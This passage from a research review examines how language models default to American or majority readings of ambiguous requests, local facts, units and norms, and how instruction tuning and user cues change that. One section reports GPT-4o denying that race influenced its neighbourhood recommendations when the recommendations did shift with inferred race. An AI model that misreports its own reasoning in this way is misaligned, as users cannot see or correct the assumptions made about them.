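The evidence is thin, however. Watanabe and colleagues discarded every answer that misnamed the colour or shape or broke the three-word format, which left 507 of 960. Only 12 of Gemma 3 4B's 60 Japanese answers remained, and in Chinese it gave too few usable answers for the farthest disk to score. Models that recognised more shapes tended to choose demonstratives more as people do, but the correlation between the number of shapes recognised and the distance from human choices was modest (−0.40) and,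 with 15 data points, could easily be due to chance.

The study also used only one prompt per language. Gemini translated it from English but left out the middle terms, so the researchers added *sono* and its Korean counterpart by hand. The pictures contain no listener, so they can't test whether a model uses *sono* for something near the listener.

Models have trouble with "this" and "that" even in English when a listener is present. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a boy and a girl facing each other across a table with four identical objects. Each participant played one of the two and chose between "I prefer" and "you prefer", and between "this one" and "that one". English speakers got both choices right 83% of the time. The best of seven models, GPT-4o, did so 70.2% of the time, even though its prompt,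 unlike the people's instructions, indicated whether the object was near the speaker.

Step-by-step instructions helped GPT-4o a little, mainly by reducing its confusion between "I" and "you", but its mistakes with "this" and "that" persisted. *This One or That One?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026), a related study of models that take images as well as text, reports accuracy of only about 2% on questions that require a change of viewpoint, in both English and Chinese. Scoring such answers as right or wrong is questionable when more than a third of English speakers read another person's "this" differently from the rest. But a score that low in both languages looks more like inability than a preference for English usage.

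## Does training make one country's readings the norm?

Questions about local facts test whether a model defaults to one country's readings more cleanly than "this" and "that" do, because anyone can look up the right answer for each country. In comparisons of base models with their tuned versions, instruction tuning makes American answers more common, but apparently in large part because tuned models list the answers for several countries at once. When a task allows only one answer, tuning makes a model give the same reading almost every time, though that reading can differ between models.

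### Counting American answers

LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, has 44 questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" and "What is the common format for dates?" Bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and found the answers for 49 locales, meaning countries or regions whose laws, units and customs determine the answer, for a total of 2,156 answers. The language of a question is the only clue to where the user lives. Spanish has 20 locales, including the United States, while Japanese, Hebrew, Hindi and Italian have one each.

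Mor-Lan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the 32, served as the judging model. It picked out the answers that each response offered as correct and left out any mentioned only for contrast. In a sample of 80 of these judgments, people agreed with 92%. The score for US bias is then:

US bias = observed share of US answers − expected share of US answers

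The observed share is the proportion of questions where the response includes the US answer. The expected share is the proportion of the language's own locales where the US answer is also correct, averaged over the questions.

A question in Indonesian about the drinking age shows why the second term matters. LocQA matches Indonesian to two locales, Indonesia and Malaysia. If 21 is the right answer in both, a model that replies "21" scores 1 − 1 = 0. If 21 were right only in Indonesia, the same reply would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a model were asked in Indonesian who the first president was and answered George Washington, it would score 1 − 0 = 1.

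On average, the US answer appeared in 50% of non-English responses, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a US bias score of 0.24. Scores for individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. A low score doesn't always mean that a model adapts well to local users, because models that gave recognisable answers less often tended to score lower. The judging model recognised no answer in about 18% of responses, but the ranking of models stayed much the same when Mor-Lan and colleagues left these out.

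Correcting for coincidences changes which topics look most American. Models gave the US answer to 59% of the questions about law and 41% of those about government and infrastructure. The expected shares were 54% and 10%, so the bias was only 0.05 for law but 0.30 for government and infrastructure. The result for law is based on a few questions, such as whether jaywalking can lead to a fine.

### Listed, chosen or substituted

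Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the US answers by how they appeared in the response:

| Type | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the US answer alongside the local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international dialling code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection: an answer that the US shares with only some of the language's locales | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model says 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
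| Erasure: the US answer in place of any local one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |
| Framing: an explicit comparison with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish about verb forms, a model adds English for comparison |

By subtraction, coincidental matches make up the remaining 16 or so of the 50 percentage points.

Erasure does the clearest harm, because the French speaker gets no correct answer. Selection is harder to judge, since any single emergency number would be wrong for some Spanish speakers. It should be judged by whether models favour the American option more than its share of speakers or countries would justify.

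Intrusion is often harmless. The Korean response says that the code depends on location and labels each code. A user in Seoul can easily find +82, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles gets the right code too. The model has surfaced the ambiguity, yet the response raises its measured US bias. An unlabelled list would be worse, because the user would have to know which code applied.

Intrusion also accounts for most of the gap between the US answer's actual share of 50% and its expected share of 26%. If every response with an intrusion had given only the local answer, the US answer would have appeared in about 32.5% of responses, reducing the excess from 24 points to 6.5. The true excess is probably somewhat larger, because the expected share assumes that a model answers every question. If the empty responses were spread evenly, the expected share would be about 21% and the excess about 11 points.

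The score can't show whether the United States gets special treatment in these lists. The judging model checked for the answers of the language's own locales and for the US answer, but not for those of other foreign countries, such as Japan's dialling code in a Korean response. A model that added the United States and nine other foreign countries to every answer would get the same score as one that added only the United States. In Spanish, a complete list would always include the US answer, because the United States is one of the 20 Spanish locales.

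Models still sometimes give the American answer even when the prompt names another country. Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the questions with the country stated, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" Among models that answered more than 70% correctly, the US answer tended to make up a larger share of the more accurate models' errors (a correlation of 0.64). The more accurate models made fewer errors overall, so they didn't necessarily give the US answer more often. But all these models know most of the local facts, which suggests that ignorance alone can't explain the remaining errors.

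### Large countries within a language

A default can also favour one country over others that share its language. Mor-Lan and colleagues divided each locale's share of the models' answers by its share of the answers in the data. A result above 1 means the locale is overrepresented in the models' answers, and a result below 1 means it is underrepresented.

In Spanish, the models favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In English, they favoured the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia.

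The scores rise slowly with the number of speakers. A country with ten times as many speakers as another scores about 0.19 higher on average. Population on this logarithmic scale explains 41% of the variation between locales, compared with 14% when representation is assumed to rise in direct proportion to population. The rest must come from other factors, which could include wealth and how much each country publishes online. If a user writes in Spanish without naming a country, population is a reasonable basis for a first guess, but a model that acts on that guess without saying so will misinform most of its users in Honduras whenever the answer there differs from the one it gives.

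### Base models and their tuned versions

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared about a dozen base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They first gave every model three examples whose answers are the same everywhere, such as "What is 2+2?" In every model family, the tuned version had a higher US bias than the base model, but its regional bias, the average distance of the locale scores from 1, tended to be lower.

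For each question, tuned models also gave more answers that were right in at least one locale. Models with larger increases in the number of these answers tended to have larger increases in US bias (correlation 0.95). The link between giving more answers and lower regional bias was weaker (0.47) and could be due to chance. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that tuning encourages models to be helpful by covering more possibilities, and that models then add the United States as the extra example.

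The score can therefore rise even as the answers become more useful. Suppose a base model, asked in Korean for the dialling code, replies "+82" 90% of the time and "+1" 10% of the time. The tuned version always gives a labelled list of both codes. The share of responses containing the US answer rises from 10% to 100%, but the share that gives a user in Korea only the wrong code falls from 10% to zero.

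The correlation of 0.95 doesn't show how much of the real increase comes from longer lists. Adding the US answer can both lengthen a list and raise the score, so list length and score are not fully independent. The correlation also reflects only differences between models, so it would be just as high if every model's score had risen by the same extra amount for reasons unrelated to lists. Comparing intrusion, selection and erasure in base and tuned models would answer the question directly, but the published breakdown doesn't do this.

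The examples in the prompt also complicate the comparison. All three had a single short answer, such as "Mercury" for the planet closest to the Sun. Base models continue text in the style of the prompt, so they may have given one answer partly because the examples did. Tuned models may have kept more to their usual style of answering.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found a similar pattern with a measure that doesn't let models answer with a list. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in an American or British form and measured how well models predicted each one. They tested five base models and their tuned versions, using pairs whose two sentences the models split into the same number of word pieces. All ten models predicted the American sentences better, and the difference was larger after tuning in all five families.

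Nayeem and Rafiei note that only a controlled experiment could show that tuning caused the increase. Tuning can also make a model's predictions more extreme in general, which would widen an existing gap without adding a new preference for American English. A preference for "color" over "colour" is about spelling, so it doesn't show that a model would also interpret a British user's request in an American sense.

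Models developed outside the United States also tend to use American English. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked models from Britain, China, France, Italy and the United Arab Emirates to answer in English, between 66% and 75% of responses were closer to American than to British usage. For American models, the range was 68% to 79%. If an American default exists in other areas, choosing a model from another country may do little to avoid it.

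### When only one reading fits

Translation is a different test, because a translator usually has to choose one reading. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), Mo, Lu and colleagues collected 2,414 Chinese phrases and sentences with two possible grammatical structures, and 3,298 similar ones with only one. They then had Qwen models translate a selection into English 50 times each.

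One of the phrases, *bǎohù zhǔrén de māo*, can mean either "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table gives the share of translations with each meaning. The rest had other meanings or were too poor to classify.

| Model | Base: cat protects owner | Base: protect the cat | Tuned: cat protects owner | Tuned: protect the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
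| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

After tuning, each of the four models gave the same reading every time. But the two smaller models settled on one reading and the two larger ones on the other, although all four come from the same developer. If tuning had taught them a shared norm for this phrase, they should all have settled on the same reading.

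Tuning didn't always strengthen the base model's preferred reading, either. The smaller models slightly preferred the reading about protecting the cat before tuning and never chose it afterwards. Qwen3 14B made a bigger switch on a phrase that can mean "fully enclosed package" or "all sealed packages", choosing the first meaning 24% of the time before tuning and 96% of the time afterwards. A base model's usual reading therefore doesn't reliably predict the finished assistant's.

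These examples are striking, but the overall loss of variety comes mostly from something other than ambiguity. Mo and colleagues grouped the 50 translations of each sentence by meaning and calculated their semantic entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of translations in each group. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 if all 50 mean the same, and about 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. Qwen2.5 7B gave these averages:

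| Average entropy | Base | Tuned | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences | 1.61 | 0.44 | 1.17 |
| Similar unambiguous sentences | 1.31 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

The base model's translations varied widely even for sentences with a single meaning, so much of that variety must have been error or drift. Tuning removed most of it for both single-meaning and ambiguous sentences. Entropy fell by about 0.24 more for the ambiguous sentences, and only this extra decrease is specific to them. Tuning does seem to suppress legitimate alternative readings, but much less than the total fall in entropy suggests.

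Mo and colleagues didn't measure which meaning Chinese speakers prefer, so their results can't show whose reading a model adopts. But they suggest that common usage matters. Almost every translation by every model, before and after tuning, gave one ambiguous sentence the meaning "it protects the weak" rather than "it's the weak that protect it". People more often talk about the weak as needing protection, and a human reader without context would probably choose the same meaning.

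### Longer lists and narrower readings

If tuning teaches a model to produce the same kind of complete, polished answer every time, the model can list more facts while giving a narrower range of readings for a sentence. It would include alternatives when the format has room for them and otherwise repeat the one it most often gives.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found both effects in Llama 2, a model from 2023. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base model and the tuned version, five times each. Most of the base model's responses argued for either yes or no, and its five responses to a question often disagreed. The tuned version presented both sides far more often, and did so consistently. Its responses averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and the overlap in vocabulary between responses to the same question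 rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

The title refers to two terms defined in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a target population does. It has Overton pluralism if each response covers the whole range of reasonable answers. Llama 2 was closer to distributional pluralism before tuning, which moved it towards Overton pluralism. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also notes that Overton pluralism needs long responses, so it isn't possible where the output has to be a single short answer.

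The Korean dialling code and the Chinese cat fit this account. A response about dialling codes can include three countries, so the tuned model's variety appears within one response instead of across several. A translation can give only one version of the cat, so the variety disappears. Spatial requests to robots and image editors are more like the translation, because a robot can put the cup in only one place. If tuning has the same effect there, a base model that varied between the near and far sides of the ball would become an assistant that always chose one side, and not necessarily the side that most people mean. None of these experiments tested spatial words, so this is a prediction.

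These changes may not require tuning. When Lake and colleagues gave the Llama 2 base model a few example answers in an assistant's style, its responses became longer and more alike without further training, though not as much as the tuned version's did. Tuning may therefore work partly by selecting a way of answering that the base model had already learned.

### The mix of pretraining text

A model could pick up a default reading from the text it first learns from, the instructions used to tune it, or the people who rank its answers. Experiments that change one of these and keep the rest the same give causal evidence. Finding the same bias in a dataset and in the models trained on it is only circumstantial evidence, because the models' bias may have come from something else.

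There is strong circumstantial evidence that pretraining text makes American readings the norm. Nayeem and Rafiei checked six large collections of pretraining text for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, and the American forms were more common in all six. They made up 73% to 87% of the spellings and 61% to 75% of the vocabulary. In 21 public datasets used for tuning, American forms made up 76% overall, and 81% in the datasets of preferences and safety ratings. These shares are similar to those in the pretraining text, so tuning data seems to continue the imbalance more than create it.

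Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a model to label which places documents in a large multilingual web collection are about. Of the Spanish documents with cultural content and an identifiable location, 32% were about Spain, 13% about Mexico and 13% about Argentina. These are three of the four countries that LocQA found over-represented in answers in Spanish. The fourth, the United States, isn't among the top five places in the Spanish documents. American answers in Spanish may therefore come from text in other languages, particularly English, though LocQA's models may have learned from very different collections.

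Causal evidence comes from models trained from scratch. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained pairs of small models on the same English-language news. One model in each pair saw every article's web address, country and continent before its text, and the other saw only the text. The researchers then asked each model questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" twice, naming a different country in the prompt each time. They counted a success if the model's preference moved towards the right answer both times.

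Models with one billion parameters succeeded 6.0% of the time when trained without the labels and 7.8% with them. Models with three billion succeeded 21.4% of the time without the labels and 24.1% with them. The labels were the only difference between models of the same size, so they must have caused these small gains. Increasing the size of the model helped much more. The experiment supports the idea that models learn competing local facts without learning where each one applies, and that ordinary training text does little to connect the facts to those places.

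Mukherjee and colleagues also trained some models on news from a single continent. Those models predicted new articles from their own continent better than articles from elsewhere, so the origin of the training text affects which text a model predicts well. Finding out whether it also determines which country a model assumes in an ambiguous question would take a further test that varies only the share of American text.

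### Less local content, and translated content

Sahu and colleagues argue that cultural content drains away during training. They labelled one public dataset for each stage, with these results:

| Stage | Share with cultural content |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 65% |
| Instruction examples | 12% |
| Preferences between answers | 18% |
| Reasoning examples | 0.8% |

The fall in cultural material isn't steady, since the preference data contain more of it than the instruction examples. The labels for what counts as cultural are also uncertain, because the labelling model's labels matched people's only weakly for English text. Much of the fall comes from the choice of subjects. For instance, nearly nine in ten reasoning examples are about mathematics. A maths problem doesn't favour the American emergency number over the Spanish one, so a shortage of local material can't by itself explain why tuned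 models give more American answers. But the shortage could give the few remaining local examples more influence.

Sahu and colleagues point out that adding languages to a dataset through translation alone doesn't change its cultural mix. A translated example can even teach a wrong association. If an English question about the emergency number has the answer 911, a faithful Spanish translation pairs a Spanish question with the American number. Similarly, a caption translated from English into Hausa would keep the English speaker's choice of "in front of", even if many Hausa speakers would describe the picture differently.

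Developers do train models on data derived from translated English. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) describes BELLE, a collection of 519,000 Chinese instructions and answers. Its creators started from translated English instructions and had ChatGPT write the answers. Although the data are in Chinese, their topics and assumptions may still come from the English originals. Translation is therefore a plausible source of an English or American default, but the evidence is circumstantial. A causal test would train two otherwise identical models, one on translated examples and the other on examples written by native speakers, and compare their readings of the same ambiguous requests.

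Two experiments by Sahu and colleagues show how hard it is to restore local knowledge. They first gave a small tuned model extra training on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset. Its accuracy on social norms barely changed (+0.2 points), while its mathematics score fell by 5 points. They then tuned a base model on the full dataset, with examples labelled by place, topic and type of cultural content. Accuracy on social norms was 8 points higher than after the same training without labels, but accuracy on BLEnD, a test of everyday local knowledge and the closest of their tests to LocQA, was 1 point lower. Labels can evidently change what a model learns from the same data, but the improvement on social norms didn't extend to knowledge of local facts.

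### The people who rank the answers

Developers usually show annotators several answers to a prompt and train the model towards the ones they prefer. Any default reading that the annotators share could reach the model this way. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three public datasets of such preferences:

| Dataset | Annotators | Comparisons | Not in English |
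|---|---|---|---|
| HH, an early dataset from Anthropic | 115 | 169,352 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 66% |

Zhang and colleagues created the last of these with annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. It covers a much wider range of countries, but none of those mentioned above that LocQA found neglected, such as Honduras, Haiti and South Africa. The composition of these datasets is also only indirect evidence about models' defaults, because it doesn't show what the annotators taught the models.

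Causal evidence shows that annotators' backgrounds can affect a model's responses. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate model responses to prompts from the same gender-related set. They tuned seven models separately on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Training on White participants' ratings led to emotional awareness scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants' ratings, and training on women's ratings made responses 3.5 points less toxic than training on men's.

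These effects are modest, and they concern tone. Ali and colleagues had participants from both the United States and Germany but didn't train separate models on each country's ratings. Comparing such models would be especially useful for spatial words, because Beller and colleagues found different mixes of projection conventions in the two countries.

How developers combine the ratings also matters. When Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority's rating. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, so more examples alone don't explain the advantage. A majority vote discards disagreement. Applied to the American participants' readings of "in front of the ball", it would turn a split of roughly three to one into a unanimous preference for the near side.

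Recruiting more varied annotators achieves little if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues tested this by varying how they produced the candidate answers while keeping the prompts and judging method the same. Two versions used independent samples, either from one model or from 21. In the third, a single model wrote four answers together, with instructions to represent diverse values. They then tried to train models towards particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied answers beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about half the time, roughly chance, for models fine-tuned on independent samples.

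This experiment is the strongest causal evidence for how a default can survive training on human preferences, although GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred answers. If every candidate answer to a Spanish question gives 911 as the emergency number, an annotator in Madrid can't teach the model 112 by choosing between them. The same obstacle would apply to readings. If every candidate picture has the cup on the near side of the ball, choosing between them can't teach the model to put it on the far side, however many annotators would have put it there.

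### Rewards for a confident answer

Another possible source is the reward used in tuning. If annotators prefer a single confident answer to one that discusses alternatives, tuning would teach models to leave the alternatives out. The translations by Mo and colleagues fit this idea, since tuned models dropped readings that their base versions had produced. But tuned models offered more alternatives in LocQA, and Lake and colleagues found two-sided answers. Both results count against a simple version of the idea.

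A reward for answers that look complete would fit all three sets of results, because a complete translation contains one reading, while a complete answer about dialling codes can contain several. But this evidence is also circumstantial, because the comparisons are between finished base and tuned models, which differ in their example answers, their preference data and often their training methods. To isolate the reward's effect, researchers would have to train the same base model twice on the same requests, once rewarding a single answer and once rewarding an answer that states its assumption.

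## Do models change their reading when they can tell who is asking?

Models change their answers when they can tell who is asking, but not reliably. They can usually name a user's country from one or two clues, but they often fail to answer in that country's units unless instructed to work out the country first. Even when a prompt names the society, models have only a weak idea of how its everyday norms differ from those of other societies.

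In LocQA, the language of the question was the only clue to where the user lived. Real conversations contain other clues, such as names, phone numbers and shops. Nobody appears to have tested whether such clues change how a model reads "in front of" or "this", so the evidence comes from tests involving units, local facts and norms.

### A thermometer with two scales

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) presents CAPRI, a test built from English conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture. One picture shows a thermometer with both Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The user ends a conversation with customer support by asking, "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The answers "104 °F" and "40 °C" describe the same temperature, but a French user would expect the second.

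CAPRI has 4,992 conversations about 172 pictures. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the conversations, 3,672, end with a question about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, and the rest concern time and quantity words. Each conversation has six versions, which for a French user of the thermometer look like this:

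| Version | Clues to the user's country |
|---|---|
| Question only | None |
| Neutral conversation | None: general phrases replace the name and phone number |
| One cue | The user gives the name Antoine, then asks the question |
| Two cues | The user also gives the number 06 12 34 56 78, then asks the question |
| Full conversation | Both cues, followed by the rest of the conversation |
| Explicit statement | The neutral conversation plus "I am from France" |

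The models had two separate tasks. One was to name the user's country, and the other was to answer the question with a number and a unit. Miao and colleagues scored only the unit, because the number is often a guess. They describe the ideal answer with a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

The sum runs over all the countries the user might come from. Suppose the cues make it 80% likely that the user is from France and 20% likely that they are from the United States, and that French users always want Celsius and Americans always want Fahrenheit. The probability of Celsius should then be 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. A model can fail by misjudging the country, by not knowing the country's units, or by not combining the two.

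To check the cues, Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot. They chose the expected unit in 91% of conversations with users from their own country, but in only 75% of those with American users. Both figures leave out participants who misunderstood the task or mostly answered wrongly, so even people who are paying attention sometimes use their own units instead.

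### Knowing the country without using its units

Miao and colleagues tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and six open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Without cues, the best model in each family almost never named the intended country, as expected, and chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time. One cue raised the success rate for countries to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. The success rate for units rose much more slowly and was still lower than the rate for countries with both cues. When the user said "I am from France", the gap between the two rates narrowed for every model except Llama.

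The models failed to adapt even though the prompt included an instruction to give an answer "customized to the user's preference and cultural background". Everyday requests seldom include such an instruction.

The overall score for units is a crude measure of adaptation, because a system can score well without adapting. Only the American users, and the British ones for speed, expect imperial units. A system that always answered in metric units and US dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations. The questions about price are a better test, since each of the ten countries has its own currency.

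Letting the models reason before answering helped. Telling them to infer the user's background first helped more, raising their success with units to at least the level of their success with countries. Most of the models evidently knew both the country and its units but didn't connect them unprompted, which again shows the difference between capability and propensity.

Smaller models gained less from the instruction. Miao and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for an explicit link from the user's country to the choice of unit, such as "the user is from China, so the unit should be km/h". With the instruction, the link appeared in 3% of cases for the smallest Gemma model, 37% for the next size up and 93% for the largest. For Qwen it rose from 71% to 97%. The search matched only set phrases and missed some links, so the true shares are probably higher. The study did not test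 any developer's strongest model, and the trend suggests that a large model that reasons by default would show a smaller gap.

### Defaults that fit none of the ten countries

The conversations without cues show what models assume about an unknown user. When asked for the user's country, the models most often said they didn't know. When they did guess, they most often chose the United States, and the larger Qwen model chose it 94% of the time. The same models mostly gave prices in US dollars, and Gemini always did. But they also mostly answered in metric units, which Americans don't normally use.

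None of the ten countries combines metric units with dollar prices, so a model that defaults to both matches no user in the test. This default also shows that a model's guess about the user's country is a poor guide to its other defaults. Word frequency in web text explains only part of the pattern. In a large collection that Miao and colleagues searched, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all other currencies combined. But imperial and metric units of area were about equally common, and imperial units of speed were more common than metric ones.

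Time and quantity words have no correct answer for each country, so Miao and colleagues measured how often a country cue changed the model's answer from the one it gave in the neutral conversation. They reasoned that if a country's cues rarely change the answer, that country must be close to the model's default. By this measure, the United States was not the closest country for any of the three models they analysed. China was the closest for Qwen, whose developer is Chinese.

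The result for Qwen rests on very few answers. Adding "I am from China" changed two of its 132 answers (1.5%), and adding "I am from the US" changed five (3.8%). Israel tied with China, and each country's percentage has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points. A low percentage is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored "I am from China" would score 0% whatever its default was.

More cues generally made answers more varied, but not necessarily more accurate. In Miao and colleagues' study of Gemini's answers about ten clock faces, a single cue changed "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. Human studies have found that communities disagree about when night begins, so changing the answer in the same way for almost every country isn't adapting to any of them.

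### Saying where you live, or only writing in the language

CAPRI's conversations are in English, which is itself a clue. In a small follow-up, Miao and colleagues translated the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. The larger Qwen model then identified the country easily even without other cues, but still gave 29% of the prices in dollars. When the conversations had both the translated language and the other cues, the share fell to 5%.

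Models can answer differently when a prompt names a place than when only the prompt's language hints at it. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, call this difference the explicit–implicit localisation gap. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

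Each question offered one American answer and one local answer, for instance two first names. The gap is a model's accuracy in English with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", minus its accuracy in the local language. It was above 10 percentage points for most of the seven models. Larger models had smaller gaps, with a fall from 35 points to 22 in the Gemma 2 family and from 37 to 20 in Llama 3.1.

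A model can show a large gap without having an American default. With Turkish questions and no stated country, the smaller Gemma 2 model chose the Turkish answer 56% of the time, so it chose the American one at most 44% of the time. With English questions, it chose the American answer 60% of the time. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. These scores suggest a weak preference at most. Inability can't explain them, because the model scored about 90% in both languages once the prompt named the country.

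The gap also mixes two effects, since a model may simply be worse at Turkish than at English. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separated them by testing about 80 models in 13 locales on general and local questions, in both English and the local language. Suppose a model scores 15 points lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 5 points lower on local questions. Using the local language has then improved the model's access to local knowledge by 10 points. The study found such an advantage in nearly all settings, often hidden by the model's weaker command of the language.

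A single local word can have much of the effect of an explicit statement. When Veselovsky and colleagues put the name of a local dish, city, currency or object before the question, the gap shrank dramatically in every model and language. One cue was much less effective in CAPRI, perhaps because the model had to come up with the right unit itself. When a question already lists the local answer among its options, such as a Turkish name, a Turkish word may be enough to tip the choice.

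Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write stories with and without a stated country. Stories with a stated country were more alike, and a judging model rated them as more stereotypical. As an alternative to naming the country in the prompt, they calculated the average difference that naming a country makes to a model's internal activity and added it while the model was answering. This raised the share of Turkish answers from 56% to 70%, compared with 91% when the prompt named Turkey. Stories written this way were nearly as varied as those with no stated country, but no readers from the countries concerned judged the stories.

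### When naming the society isn't enough

Models mostly know the facts about units and pumpkins, but norms are harder for them. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each named society.

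The models made the societies look too similar, with a spread of estimates across societies only 43% to 49% as large as in the survey. They were also poor at telling which societies were more permissive, as their estimates had an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 with the survey results. They ranked scenarios within one society much better (0.83 to 0.87), so they had a good general idea of what people find acceptable. Accuracy also varied with the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking, perhaps because people write more about how societies differ on kissing.

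Asking in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation. But the added variation didn't always make the estimates more accurate. When Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of their languages, using each society's own language brought the estimated differences closer to the real ones in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model's estimates reflected how their ratings differed, in either English or Arabic.

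When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. These default ratings resembled the models' estimates for Americans more than they resembled Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness among the 90 societies. The survey's participants were mostly students and not representative of their countries, though limiting the comparison to students made little difference to GPT-5's results.

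A model prompted to answer for another country can also move away from its default without getting closer to that country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' survey answers and the profiles of several countries. Without a cultural prompt, GPT-5 was closest to the United States, at a distance of 87. When it was prompted for Japan, its distance from the United States rose to 318, but its distance from Japan barely changed, from 255 to 253. DeepSeek V3.1 did move closer to Japan, from 252 to 98.

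### The case against guessing who the user is

A model that infers a user's background and adapts to it may be stereotyping them. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) gave seven models about 120,000 artificial requests for advice on American universities and neighbourhoods. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with a racial group, and some gave no clue. Hints alone shifted the recommendations towards places with more people of the presumed race, though less than explicit statements did.

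The models often denied this. When GPT-4o said that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users had on average 15.9% Black residents, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no clue to the user's race. A user who asks why they got an answer may therefore not find out that the model made a guess about them, and so may not be able to correct it.

Such guesses can easily be wrong, since people of any background may enjoy Japanese films. Migrants, bilinguals and travellers are especially likely to give cues that point to different backgrounds. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models can guess wrong even when users state the facts. Its simulated users first stated their age, gender, race or economic status, then mentioned food or hobbies stereotypically associated with another group. All three models tested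 sometimes inferred a different gender from the one stated. The study didn't cover nationality, but a similar error could lead a model to give prices in rupees to someone who has said they live in Canada and then asks about Indian cooking.

Models may also be reacting to the clue more than to the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used names, earlier conversations and explicit statements to signal that American users were Black or White. They also used dialect to signal that some users were Black. With the same type of clue, the models' answers shifted in almost the same way for Black and White users (correlation 0.98), but the shifts for a single group were less alike across different types of clue (correlation 0.66). Gemini's move from "evening" to "night" for nine countries at once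 would fit this explanation.

Relying on language alone doesn't avoid the problem. *StereoTales* (2026) reports that the harmful stereotypes models express, and the groups they target, change with the language. A model that adopts a community's readings may also pick up its prejudices.

Ignoring clues about who is asking also favours some users, because the model's default suits some people better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that fitted them. They argue that models should indicate when an inferred identity has influenced an answer and let users control this.

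### Are spatial words more like units or norms?

Miao and colleagues chose units because they are relatively safe to adapt. Most countries have one official system, and using Celsius assumes nothing about the user's values or abilities. Telling someone how their society judges flirting involves such assumptions, and the 90-society study suggests they would often be wrong.

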